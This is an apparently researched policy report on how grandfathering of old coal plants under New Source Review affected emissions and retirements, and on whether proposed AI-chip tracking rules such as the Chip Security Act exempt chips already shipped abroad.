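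They then tracked monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the plants in the first phase of the Acid Rain Program. They compared each plant's emissions before and after October 1998, when the industry began to expect lawsuits. A plant whose predicted chance of a lawsuit was 28 percentage points higher cut its emissions by about 10% more. A plant almost certain to face a lawsuit cut them by about a third. Emissions at the plants that EPA did sue were about 18% lower after the announcement than before October 1998.

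Part of the reduction came from burning coal with less sulfur, and Keohane and colleagues infer that owners also ran the plants less. Owners could do both without modifying the boiler, so they reduced the risk of a lawsuit without risking the exemption. The strategy seems to have worked. After adjusting for the most likely targets also cutting the most, Keohane and colleagues found that plants whose emissions rose in the last year before the lawsuits were more likely to be sued.

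Their results conflict less than they seem to with Bushnell and Wolfram's finding of no discernible effect on emissions. The median plant had only a 7% chance of a lawsuit, and at that probability the predicted cut in emissions is about 3%. A cut that small could easily go undetected in an average over all plants without scrubbers.

However, some of the reductions in 2000 may have had nothing to do with NSR. Keohane and colleagues chose these plants because their rules stayed the same from 1995 to 1999, but the data continue through 2000, when the Acid Rain Program reduced the plants' allowances. The dirtiest plants had the most to cut and were also the most likely to face a lawsuit. Keohane and colleagues did check that the likely targets had not begun to cut emissions in 1997, but this does not rule out an effect from the smaller allowances in 2000.

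Chan and Zhou (2021), in *Regulatory spillover and climate co-benefits*, studied carbon dioxide, which NSR did not then target. They also used each plant's estimated chance of a lawsuit and found that a 1% higher chance reduced its carbon dioxide emissions by 0.3%, an effect they compare to a carbon tax of $10 a ton. Most of the reduction came from owners shutting down coal plants or single units, much as Ameren later did at Rush Island. These closures are the clearest sign in these studies that enforcing the modification rule shortened the lives of old plants.

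### What a lenient modification rule was worth

Investors also thought the modification rule cost owners money. Before the 2000 presidential election, they expected George W. Bush to interpret NSR more narrowly than Al Gore. *Bush v. Gore and the effect of New Source Review* (Lange and Linn, 2008) uses changes in utilities' share prices around the disputed result to estimate that investors expected the average boiler to be worth $38 million more under Bush.

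For a boiler of 251 megawatts, the average size of the exempt boilers in Bialek and colleagues' data, that is about $150 per kilowatt, a substantial part of the price of a scrubber. The figure measures only what owners gained from being able to repair an exempt plant with less risk, because the plants would have been exempt under Gore too. Share prices also respond to everything else that investors expect from a president, and it is hard to be sure that a study has removed all of those effects.

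Lange and Linn also estimated the pollution from the additional electricity that the boilers would generate over their lives under Bush. They expected it to exceed the pollution from generating the same electricity with natural gas by 19 million tons of SO2, 5.9 million tons of nitrogen oxides and 980 million tons of carbon dioxide. Those totals depend on owners getting the lenient treatment that investors expected, but the courts blocked the most generous part of it, the 20% rule.

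## Would the old plants have survived without the exemption?

An exemption can be worth a lot to an owner whose plant would have stayed open without it. In the 1990s, coal plants with sunk construction costs made some of the cheapest electricity in the United States, and adding a scrubber would seldom have changed that. When gas later became cheap, many old coal plants closed even though the exemption was still in force. Both facts suggest that the exemption did not keep most old plants open.

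### The cost of holding every plant to the same standard

In 1998 Biewald and colleagues estimated what would happen if all coal plants had to match the emissions of new ones. They used 1996 data on 886 generating units, which produced about half of US utilities' electricity that year. They set limits of 0.3 pounds of SO2 and 0.15 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu, roughly what a new coal plant had to achieve. Owners could trade allowances, so only the fleet as a whole had to meet the limits. In the calculation, some owners switched to low-sulfur coal and others added scrubbers, starting where the cost per ton was lowest.

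Biewald and colleagues then compared each unit with a new gas plant, the usual choice for new capacity at the time. The gas plant's price had to cover its construction, while the coal unit had to cover only its fuel, running costs, new controls and any allowances.

| | 1996 rules | New-plant standards for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of coal power, per megawatt-hour | $21.10 | $29.50 |
| Coal units more expensive than new gas | 20 | 97 |
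| SO2 from the 886 units | 9.7 million tons | 2.4 million tons |
| Nitrogen oxides from the 886 units | 4.4 million tons | 1.1 million tons |

The 97 units were about half the average size and made up 6% of capacity, so 94% of coal capacity was still cheaper than gas. The controls cost $9.2 billion a year, enough to raise the average retail price of electricity by 4%. The fall in SO2 equalled about 40% of emissions from all American sources. Biewald and colleagues thought even 97 was an overestimate, because the owner of a threatened unit could renegotiate its coal contract, cut maintenance or run it for fewer hours. A later journal article, *Grandfathering and coal plant emissions* (Ackerman, Biewald and colleagues, 1999), has the same five authors, so the two publications should count as one estimate.

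Almost all of the reduction in this scenario comes from plants that stay open. If these numbers are right, the exemption increased pollution mainly by letting plants run without controls, and much less by keeping them from closing.

### How this fits with the measured effect on retirement

Bialek and colleagues found in 2025 that the exemption cut a boiler's yearly chance of retiring by 60%. That result agrees with the 94% figure for roughly the first five years but not for the following fifteen. Biewald and colleagues counted the units that would become uncompetitive at once, while Bialek and colleagues measured closures year after year. At the retirement rates in the 2025 study, the share of boilers still running after five years is 11 percentage points higher with the exemption, and the 97 threatened units were also 11% of all the units in the 1998 study. After twenty years, the difference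 is 28 points.

The snapshot also doesn't show how close many of the other plants came to costing more than new gas plants. On the 1998 study's assumptions, a new gas plant running as many hours as the average coal unit would have cost about $36 per megawatt-hour. The average coal unit cost $15 less than that under the existing rules, but only $6 less under the uniform ones. Suppose that upkeep rises by $1 per megawatt-hour every year as a plant ages. The average plant would then stay cheaper than gas for about 15 years with the exemption and about 6 years without it. That difference of about nine years is just above the earlier estimate of five to eight extra years.

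Trading explains some of the gap too. Old units tend to run less as newer ones take over, and Biewald and colleagues put the cost of keeping one available at around $20 per kilowatt a year, compared with $36 for a new gas turbine that runs only at peak times. Their cost figures imply that a scrubber would add at least $27 a year before it removed any sulfur, which would make the old unit more expensive than the turbine. With trading, the owner could buy SO2 allowances instead. For a typical older unit running 1,000 hours a year, these would cost about $8 per kilowatt at the study's average clean-up cost of $900 a ton, and the unit would survive. New Source Review did not give owners of new boilers that choice, so holding each old unit to the actual NSR rules would probably have closed more than 97 units.

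The evidence still conflicts somewhat. Average operating and maintenance costs at coal plants had been flat since the mid-1980s, even before adjusting for inflation, so the typical plant's cost advantage over gas was hardly shrinking. That plant would have stayed open through the 1990s with or without the exemption. It is therefore hard to believe that the exemption cut closures by 60% for every kind of plant in that decade. An effect that large is more plausible for small or little-used units, and for the years after gas prices fell, which Bialek and colleagues' working paper also covers.

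### Utilities that expected regulation

A company is more likely to replace a working plant if the new one is much better, but for decades new coal plants were not much better than old ones. American fossil-fuel plants turned 32.3% of their fuel's energy into electricity on average in 1961 and 33.5% in 1996, according to Biewald and colleagues. Because a new coal plant saved little fuel, companies had little reason to rush to build one, even without a scrubber requirement.

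Utilities had begun preparing for regulation before 1970, so the date of the exemption can also mislead. The original Clean Air Act of 1963 gave the federal government the power to act against air pollution, although officials hardly used it. Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, argue that it led utilities to expect further regulation. In their model, a company that builds a plant can pay for cleaner equipment at the start or wait to see whether a law passes. It waits if adding the equipment later would be cheap, but if that would be very expensive, it is worth paying early for some protection, and more so when a law looks likely.

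Several changes in the 1960s fit this account:

- Chimneys became much taller late in the decade, by more than the growth in generator size would explain.
- Patents for power systems rose sharply from the middle of the decade.
- Utilities became less likely to build in counties with an air pollution monitor.
- The Federal Power Commission, which then regulated utilities, reported for 1970 that many coal units would have room for sulfur-removal equipment once it was ready.

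The main evidence is a comparison by Clay and colleagues of coal plants in non-attainment counties with plants elsewhere, before and after 1972. In their 2024 revision, non-attainment status lowered productivity (the electricity a plant got from its fuel, workers and equipment) by 16%. Plants built before 1963 accounted for the whole loss, with no measurable loss among those built from 1963 to 1971. Plants built before 1955 lost about as much as those built from 1955 to 1962, so the change came abruptly with the 1963 Act. If companies had simply prepared more for plants they expected to operate longer under future rules, the losses should have shrunk gradually from one generation of plants to the next.

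Utilities did not generally close the older plants. Output at pre-1963 plants in non-attainment counties dropped after 1972 while their capacity stayed stable, and plants built after 1972 made up most of the difference. After more than ten years of non-attainment, an older plant had lost an estimated 58% of its output. Yet plants in these counties tended to last longer, as the exemption should cause where the rules for new plants were strictest. This is only a correlation, and Bialek and colleagues found the opposite for small boilers after 1990. They also found that exempt boilers ran more hours. The fall in output doesn't contradict that finding, because Clay and colleagues compared exempt plants with one another, and state limits were tighter in non-attainment counties.

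The same study gives a rough cost for the scrubber requirement. Non-attainment raised the price old plants paid for coal by 4.1%, or about $1.3 million a year per plant, mostly because they switched to cleaner coal. Building and running a scrubber cost the average plant built between 1978 and 1994 about $8.0 million a year. Clay and colleagues conclude that without the requirement, utilities would probably have continued to build many plants without scrubbers. For a utility still choosing coal in the 1980s, the difference of nearly $7 million a year was a substantial reason to keep an old plant rather than build a new one.

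### Cheap gas and falling demand

The large wave of retirements came later, and the exemption had little to do with its timing. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, modelled 3,500 generating units on the eastern grid, which stretches from the Great Plains to the Atlantic. The model simulates which units companies build and retire, which ones get pollution controls, and how much each runs in every hour of the year.

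Linn and McCormack started with the units running in 2005 and the government's forecasts for 2015, then replaced the forecasts with what happened. Forecasters had expected electricity use in the East to grow by 23%, but it fell by 9%. The price of gas fell by 50% rather than the expected 19%, and wind power grew sixteenfold rather than by 15%.

| Conditions in 2015 | Average yearly profit per megawatt of coal capacity | Coal capacity retired as a result |
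|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2005 | $320,000 | – |
| Actual electricity use | $220,000 | 1.1 gigawatts |
| Actual wind power | $290,000 | None |
| Actual fuel prices | $90,000 | None |
| All three | $30,000 | 31.6 gigawatts |
| All three, plus caps on nitrogen oxides | $30,000 | 35.0 gigawatts |
| All three, plus the caps and the 2012 mercury rule | $40,000 | 40.7 gigawatts |

No single change closed many plants, because coal had been profitable enough to withstand any one of them. Together, the three market changes explain 99% of the fall in profits and about 80% of the retirements, and the two regulations explain the other 20% of retirements. Under the 2005 forecasts, the caps on nitrogen oxides would have cost $2.9 billion a year and closed no coal plants.

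That split depends on the order in which the model introduces the changes. Linn and McCormack added the regulations last, when many plants were already close to shutting, and this closed 9 gigawatts of capacity. Market conditions alone would not have closed these plants, but the regulations were not the only cause.

The model does well where it can be checked. About 41 gigawatts of coal capacity on the eastern grid stopped operating between 2005 and 2015, almost exactly what the model predicts, and 96% of the plants it predicted would survive did. It assumes that companies in 2005 correctly foresaw the next ten years, so it is a better guide to which plants closed than to when they closed.

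Linn and McCormack's profit figures help show when the exemption mattered, although they did not model New Source Review. Under the 2005 forecasts, a typical coal plant would have earned enough profit to buy a scrubber in 7 to 18 months, depending on which of the earlier cost estimates is right. A plant like that did not need an exemption to stay open. By 2015 the average profit had fallen to about $30 per kilowatt a year. Based on the 1998 study's figures, a scrubber would have cost $31 to $41 per kilowatt a year, including running costs and with the purchase price spread over its life, which would have wiped out the profit. An owner who still had no scrubber in 2015 could well have closed the plant if forced to buy one.

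The exemption should therefore matter most for plants with thin margins. It makes little difference to a very profitable plant, and it cannot keep open a plant that loses money every hour it runs.

### What keeps old plants open now

Several recent federal decisions help coal plants stay open whether or not they are exempt. The most direct are emergency orders from the Department of Energy, which can require a plant to keep running under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. On 23 May 2025 the department used this power on the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before the owner planned to close it. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department has renewed this one repeatedly. By the end of 2025 it had also issued orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The owners of these plants had already decided to close them, even with the exemption.

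EPA has also withdrawn rules that applied to old and new plants alike. In 2026 it repealed the stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals that it had adopted in 2024, but left the 2012 rule in place. The repeal by itself probably keeps few plants open. In Linn and McCormack's model, the entire 2012 rule caused only 5.6 gigawatts of capacity to close, and the repealed limits just tightened that rule.

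The repeal of most federal carbon standards for power plants, in September 2026, could matter more. The 2024 version would have required coal plants meant to run past 2038 to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide, starting in 2032. Biewald and colleagues predicted in 1998 that only carbon rules were likely to stop the growth of coal power. They underestimated gas but were right about carbon rules. Coal plants emit about a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, twice as much as new gas plants. When Biewald and colleagues added a charge of $10 a ton to their uniform standards, about a third of coal generation became more expensive than new gas. They expected the real effect to be smaller, because coal owners would cut other costs.

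Data centres are also adding to electricity demand, which had barely grown for years. In Linn and McCormack's model, weak demand alone cut coal plants' profits by almost a third, so strong demand should restore some of them. Every plant that can run benefits, but existing plants benefit most because a new one takes years to build, even if EPA adopts its May 2026 proposal on early construction.

### What the exemption explains in each period

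The exemption explains little of why the old plants survived before 1978. Most of them were not yet old, new plants could meet the federal standard by burning low-sulfur coal, and a new coal plant was hardly more efficient than an existing one. Local limits made the oldest plants run less but did not close them.

The case that the exemption kept old plants running is strongest from 1978 until the early 1990s. Replacing an old coal plant with a new one then meant buying a scrubber, and gas was not yet the usual choice. Spare capacity and slow growth in demand would have delayed many replacements anyway. The best data on individual boilers start in 1985 or 1990, so judgments about most of this period rest on theory and the early regional studies.

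After gas became the normal replacement for old plants in the 1990s, the scrubber requirement no longer made replacing them much more expensive. But the exemption still spared old plants from installing scrubbers. Without it, some small and little-used units would have closed, while most large plants would have paid for scrubbers and kept running.

From about 2008, cheap gas and weak demand determined how many coal plants closed, and the exemption could only affect which ones closed first. Owners who had never bought a scrubber could keep their plants open a little longer, although the emissions caps and the mercury rule had begun to remove that advantage. When an emergency order keeps a plant open today, the exemption lowers its running costs but does not affect the decision to keep it open.

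## What could replace a permanent exemption?

Congress never set a date by which exempt coal plants had to meet the standards for new ones. It could have applied one standard to every plant, ended the exemption after some years, or set a deadline for retrofits. It could also have capped total emissions and required the owners of both old and new plants to hold permits, as it did for sulfur dioxide in 1990 with the Acid Rain Program. Anyone proposing one of these as a replacement has to answer the arguments for an exemption.

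### The case for exempting existing units

Retrofitting an old plant usually costs more than building a new one to the same standard. In the panel discussion published by Revesz and colleagues, William Bumpers put the price of scrubbers for a 600-megawatt coal plant at about $500 million, or more than $800 per kilowatt. His figure is well above the EPA range that GAO cites, and he represented plant owners. But his main point, that the expense is very hard to justify for a small, inefficient plant that is 35 to 40 years old, holds at lower prices too.

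Owners also made their investments under the old rules. The U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and owners sometimes argue that a costly new rule amounts to a taking. In *Prospective Grandfathering*, Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018) think that the claims gas plant owners might bring against future carbon limits would probably fail. But with billions of dollars at stake, raising the government's chance of losing by a few percentage points adds hundreds of millions to a rule's expected cost, which may be enough to deter the government from adopting it.

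But courts protect only reasonable expectations. After Montana stopped game farms from charging hunters to shoot their animals, the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim from the owners because they should have known that their controversial business might face tighter rules. By that reasoning, a utility that built a coal plant in 1960 had a better claim than one that paid for a life extension in 1995.

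The most practical argument for an exemption is that a law may not pass without one. *Grandfathering* (Damon, Cole and colleagues, 2019) looked at cases ranging from long-lived systems of shared property to climate negotiations, and concluded that favouring existing users is sometimes the only possible mechanism. It also found that existing users then lose their incentive to cut pollution before a rule arrives.

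None of these arguments requires an exemption to be permanent. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and are not justified by fairness.

### What the alternatives would do to an old machine

We can use the earlier example of an ageing machine to compare the options. New machines cost 25 more to buy and 0.5 more a year to run. Suppose adding the controls to an old machine also costs 25, and the price of the product still has to cover the cost of new machines.

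| Rule for existing machines | Retirement age, machine now 5 years old | Retirement age, machine now 20 years old | Value of the 20-year-old machine to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on any machine | 30 | 30 | 11.1 |
| Permanent exemption | 35.8 | 35.8 | 27.7 |
| New standard applies at once | 33.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Retrofit deadline in five years | 33.5 | 25 | 14.8 |
| Exemption until age 30 | 30 | 30 | 24.0 |
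| Permits that cost an old machine 1 a year | 31.3 | 31.3 | 14.2, plus any free permits |

Applying the new standard immediately removes the cost gap, but owners scrap every machine older than about 18 years, because its remaining years are worth less than the retrofit. If retrofits cost 50% more, the cut-off falls to about 15 years. In practice, so many closures would raise the price of the product, which would keep some of the machines running. Coal plants in the 1990s also had wider margins than these machines, so Biewald and colleagues expected uniform standards to make only 97 of 886 units more expensive than new gas.

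Ending the exemption at age 30 lets the machine run as long as it would have without any rule. It also leaves the owner better off than with no rule (24.0 compared with 11.1), because the rule raises the price of the product while the machine is still exempt, so the owner has little ground to complain of unfair treatment.

### Standards and deadlines for existing plants

Some states tried to hold old plants to strict limits in the 1970s. According to Oren, Indiana originally limited plants near the Kentucky border to 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million Btu, the same as the federal limit for new plants. Many states dropped such targets after the oil embargo.

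The Clean Water Act is the usual example of a gentler approach. It first required existing polluters to use the "best practicable" technology, and seven years later the "best available", which was much closer to the standard for new sources. Jack Lienke told the 2016 panel that this had been very effective. A phased standard spreads the cost over several years and lets owners close nearly worn-out plants before the stricter stage begins.

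Oren offers a counter-example from the same law. Power plants draw in cooling water from rivers and lakes, which kills many fish and other organisms, and in 1972 Congress told EPA to require the best technology available for reducing the harm. EPA did not set the standards until 2004. In the meantime the states decided case by case, under pressure to accommodate local industry. Oren therefore doubts that a federal mandate for old coal plants would have achieved as much as Revesz and Lienke assume. His example is a single provision about a less prominent problem than air pollution, but it suggests that passing the law is only part of the difficulty.

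### An exemption with an end date

Revesz suggested to the panel that an exemption could last for the useful life a plant had when the law passed, not counting any years the exemption itself added, or for the period over which owners write off their investment. He thought the rule on major modifications, which Congress used instead of an end date, had proved a poor substitute.

Cities already use time limits of this kind. When a zoning change bans a type of business, the city may let existing ones stay for a set number of years, and in many states it can then close them without compensation. Mississippi's highest court upheld such a limit for billboards, but Pennsylvania's struck one down for an adult bookstore.

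Serkin and Vandenbergh propose that a state announce strict limits on gas plants now but apply them in about thirty years, so that investors have time to recover their money. Even without a binding rule, a state could use official reports and permits to tell owners how long they can expect to run a gas plant, which would make later claims of surprise less credible. The proposal should be easier to enact than a retrofit mandate because it costs owners almost nothing today.

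But a distant end date also gives owners decades to get it changed. Revesz warned that any exemption attracts lobbying because it is so valuable. For example, EPA repealed most federal carbon standards in 2026, six years before coal plants would have had to add controls. An end date removes the reason to delay retirement only if owners believe the government will keep to it.

### How the Acid Rain Program charged exempt plants

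Under the Acid Rain Program, the owner of a plant can use an allowance, which covers one ton of SO2, in the year it is issued for or save it for later. Congress gave most of the allowances to existing plants free of charge. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, gives the basic formula for the phase that began in 2000:

allowances per year = fuel burned × the lower of 1.2 pounds and the plant's 1985 emission rate

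Fuel is the average amount burned per year from 1985 to 1987, in millions of Btu, and the rate is in pounds of SO2 per million Btu. Dividing the result by 2,000 converts it from pounds to tons.

The boiler from the earlier example emits 15,000 tons of SO2 a year. If its coal gives off 2.5 pounds per million Btu, and the boiler burned the same amount in the 1980s, it gets 7,200 allowances a year under the formula. The owner has to buy the other 7,800 or cut emissions.

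Because the formula uses only figures from the 1980s, the owner still receives the free allowances after closing the boiler and can sell them. Running the boiler therefore uses 15,000 allowances that the owner must either buy or give up the chance to sell. Suppose an allowance costs $200 and the boiler earns $2.5 million a year before the cost of allowances.

| Rule | Owner's yearly income if the boiler runs | Owner's yearly income if it closes | Better choice |
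|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, no allowances needed | $2.5 million | 0 | Run |
| Free allowances that stop when the boiler closes | $0.94 million | 0 | Run |
| Free allowances that continue after it closes | $0.94 million | $1.44 million | Close |
| No free allowances | –$0.5 million | 0 | Close |

In both of the last two rows, closing is better by $0.5 million. Free allowances make the owner $1.44 million a year richer but do not affect the decision. This is why Stavins argues that cap-and-trade gives owners the right incentives about retirement however the government first distributes the allowances. The second row is the design to avoid, because an owner who loses the allowances by closing has a reason to keep the boiler running.

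The argument assumes that allowances are easy to sell. Nash points out that when trading is costly, the first allocation can affect who ends up holding the permits. Free allocation also favours existing owners over newcomers, who may have to buy permits at auction. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, attributes this to policymakers having to contend with established businesses and their settled expectations, the same political problem that lies behind weaker standards for old plants.

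Basing free permits on past behaviour causes a further problem if owners expect it. Costello and Grainger find in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that firms change how much they extract or pollute before a market starts if they expect one, with large effects on welfare. Nash proposes using years that have already passed. For example, when regulators shared out halibut and sablefish quotas in the 1990s, they counted only boats that had landed fish between 1988 and 1990. A later cut-off would have encouraged people to buy boats just to qualify. Nash admits that firms will learn to expect this too, so he suggests that governments vary the years they choose.

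The acid rain formula limited the reward for past pollution, because no plant received allowances for more than 1.2 pounds per million Btu. But a plant that burned the same amount of fuel as the boiler in the example, and had already cut its rate to 0.8 pounds by 1985, received a third fewer allowances. Its owner would have done better to wait, which is the weakness Damon and colleagues describe.

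### What happened to emissions

Power plants' SO2 emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 11 million in 2000. Some owners of old plants installed scrubbers, according to Oren, and others switched to low-sulfur coal. The program wasn't the only cause, because cheaper rail freight had also made low-sulfur coal from the western states more attractive.

Bialek and colleagues estimated 1.6 million extra tons of pollution for 1998, which suggests that old plants did not become as clean as new ones, though the cap-and-trade program did not yet cover all the major plants that year. Once a cap covers every plant and is tight enough to matter, an extra ton from an exempt boiler uses an allowance that another plant would have used, so it changes where or when the pollution occurs but not the total over time. People living near the old boiler may still breathe more of it, and for that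 reason Stavins assumes that local air-quality standards would stay in force.

The program also left part of the cost gap in place, because new plants still needed scrubbers. On the 1998 figures given earlier, a scrubber for the example boiler, which produces about 200 megawatts, would cost $6 million to $8 million a year. If it removed 90% of the sulfur, it would save 13,500 allowances, worth $2.7 million at $200 each, or between a third and a little under half of its cost. Allowances would have to sell for roughly $460 to $610 each to cover all of it, and in the 1990s they mostly sold for less than $200.

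Congress could have closed the rest of the gap by dropping the scrubber requirement for new plants, since the cap already limited total emissions. Revesz argued to the panel that standards for new and old plants have to be set together. He said economists and lawmakers had tended to choose the best standard for new plants before asking how to treat old ones, which led to very strict rules for new plants and very lax ones for old plants. Stavins would selectively phase out age-based rules and replace them with binding limits on pollution. For coal plants, that would have meant confronting the producers of high-sulfur coal, who had wanted the scrubber requirement.

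Even with free allowances, the 1990 law needed a further concession to coal interests. William Rosenberg, who ran EPA's air office at the time, told the panel that Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia had offered to release coal-state interests to support the bill in return for a $5 billion program to develop cleaner ways of using coal, and the White House agreed. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that the legislation had taken ten years to pass but had led to far less litigation than most other clean-air programs. He also stressed that the system depends heavily on reliable measurement. Plants have to monitor their emissions continuously, and owners fear worse penalties for tampering with the readings than for exceeding their limits.

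## Do plans to track AI chips exempt the chips already shipped?

The Acid Rain Program could charge exempt plants because every plant had to measure its emissions. Governments have no comparable record of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, but some reach Chinese companies through buyers in other countries.

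The main American plan for tracking AI chips is the Chip Security Act, which was close to passing Congress in early December 2026. It has no clause that exempts older chips, but its requirements apply when someone ships a chip abroad or passes it to a new user there, so they would mostly not cover a chip that stays where it is. Neither the bill nor the reporting on it mentions New Source Review, so the comparison with coal plants is an inference.

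### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is a list of who owns each chip and where it is, like a government's register of cars. It doesn't depend on any feature of the chip, so it can include chips of any age. Location verification means confirming where a chip is, through technical methods or reporting. An inspector can visit the data centre and count the chips, or the company that controls them can regularly confirm in writing that none are missing.

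The more technical method is a ping. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

d ≤ 200 × t/2

where d is the distance to the chip in kilometres and t is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a signal can take an indirect route. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 and that it can show which country a chip is in.

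The server also has to verify which chip replied. Newer chips can prove their identity to a distant computer with a cryptographic key, a process called attestation. The Chip Security Act uses the same word for a company's written confirmation.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected it to cost the government about $12 million by 2031. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it.

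On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland reports in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators made minimal changes to it. They had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one seems likely to pass. A researcher quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also expected President Trump to sign it, because he wants the military spending.

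Bill Huizenga, a Michigan congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, filed a full version of it in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Re-exporting means sending a chip from one foreign country to another, and a transfer is roughly a change of user or use within the same country. The mechanism has to show whether the chip has gone illegally to a country such as China. Inspections, written confirmations and pings would all qualify.

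The bill would treat individual chips roughly as follows.

| Chip | Would the requirement apply? |
|---|---|
| New chip sold to a data centre in the United States | No |
| New chip exported to Malaysia after the rule starts | Yes |
| Chip exported to Malaysia before the rule, still with the same user | Probably not |
| The same chip, resold to another Malaysian company after the rule starts | Yes |
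| Used chip exported from the United States after the rule starts | Yes |

The third row is closest to the coal exemption, and it depends on how Commerce reads the bill. The original version, which the House Select Committee on China published, required companies to fit location verification before export. The newer wording requires that a mechanism secure the chip, which also allows for checks that continue after export, so it could arguably cover chips already abroad. But any stricter mechanisms that Commerce adds later would apply only when a chip is exported or transferred, and the bill has no provision for retrofitting chips that stay where they are.

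The bill defines covered chips by their export classification, not by when they were made, so it isn't vintage-differentiated regulation in the strict sense. It applies to an old chip that moves between countries but not to a new one that stays in the United States. A coal plant lost its exemption through a major modification, whereas a chip abroad would lose its exemption by moving or changing hands. The chip's owner could repair it on site and run it indefinitely, without worrying, as a coal plant's owner had to, about whether a repair was routine.

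Commerce would also get some power over chips already abroad. It could check the ownership and location of any chip that someone "has exported" and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, which is close to a registry. But it wouldn't have to do either, and the duty to provide information falls on people involved with chips "being exported", so an owner who isn't exporting anything might have no clear obligation to help. How much the exemption matters could therefore depend on how actively Commerce uses this power.

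### How much could compliance cost?

The scrubber requirement kept old plants running because scrubbers were expensive. Huizenga's version does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to a chip, or features that limit what the chip can do, such as a remote off switch. Commerce can also accept different mechanisms from different companies and regions. The main ways to comply are therefore paperwork, visits and software, so the cost gap between tracked and exempt chips could be small.

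The bill could favour tracked chips. Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days, and can use the report to recommend looser export limits for chips that carry a security mechanism. If tracked chips could go to countries that untracked ones could not, some owners would want tracking. New coal plants got no such benefit for installing scrubbers.

A later round of tougher rules could be an exception. Commerce would review the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three years, and it could require better ones within two years of a review. It could also waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage. A company exporting chips in 2028 therefore can't be sure what it will have to do in 2031. A chip already abroad avoids that uncertainty if it stays with the same user.

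### Export rules and rented chips

Tracking a chip doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in other countries without owning the hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have done this, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

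According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the new rules require a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. The requirement applies to shipments, so an operator that already has its chips and orders no more would not need a licence. But an operator that wants more chips might have to stop renting its old ones to Chinese companies, because otherwise its supplier would need a licence for the new ones. The rule would then cover old chips whenever the data centre expanded.

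Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate the renting of AI chips. In principle, that could cover a chip no matter when it was shipped, because each new rental would take place after the rule took effect.

### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia introduced a software tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Data centre operators install it on their servers, and it reports the condition and location of their GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

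Unlike the Chip Security Act's requirements, this duty applies to the operator, so it should cover chips the operator already has, though Nvidia did not say so explicitly. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed penalties. Nvidia's main leverage is probably that neoclouds want to keep buying its chips. An operator that has stopped buying, perhaps because it is happy with its older chips, has less reason to cooperate.

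### A licence to run a chip

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the Chip Security Act with Huizenga, plans to go further by proposing a law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The requirement would apply to the use of a chip, as the Acid Rain Program applied to a plant's emissions, so lawmakers would have to deliberately exempt old chips. Foster has not published a text, and how the requirement would treat older chips is unknown.

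A registry could also require every owner above a certain size to report the chips they hold. An international agreement to limit the computing power available for AI would need something like this, because when it took effect, all of that computing power would come from chips already made.

| Plan | When the duty applies | Chips already shipped | What an older chip would need |
|---|---|---|---|
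| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Export, re-export or transfer abroad | Probably outside until they move, but Commerce may check them | An inspection, written confirmation or software |
| Commerce's November 2026 rules | Shipment to a data centre with barred customers | No new licence | Nothing |
| Nvidia's requirement | While a non-US neocloud operates Nvidia chips | Probably included | Software, if the chip supports it |
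| Foster's planned bill | Operation | Not yet known | A way to verify a licence |

### Can older chips comply?

Inspections and written confirmations work for a chip of any age. Pings are harder to use with old chips, which may not be able to prove their identity as securely as new ones.

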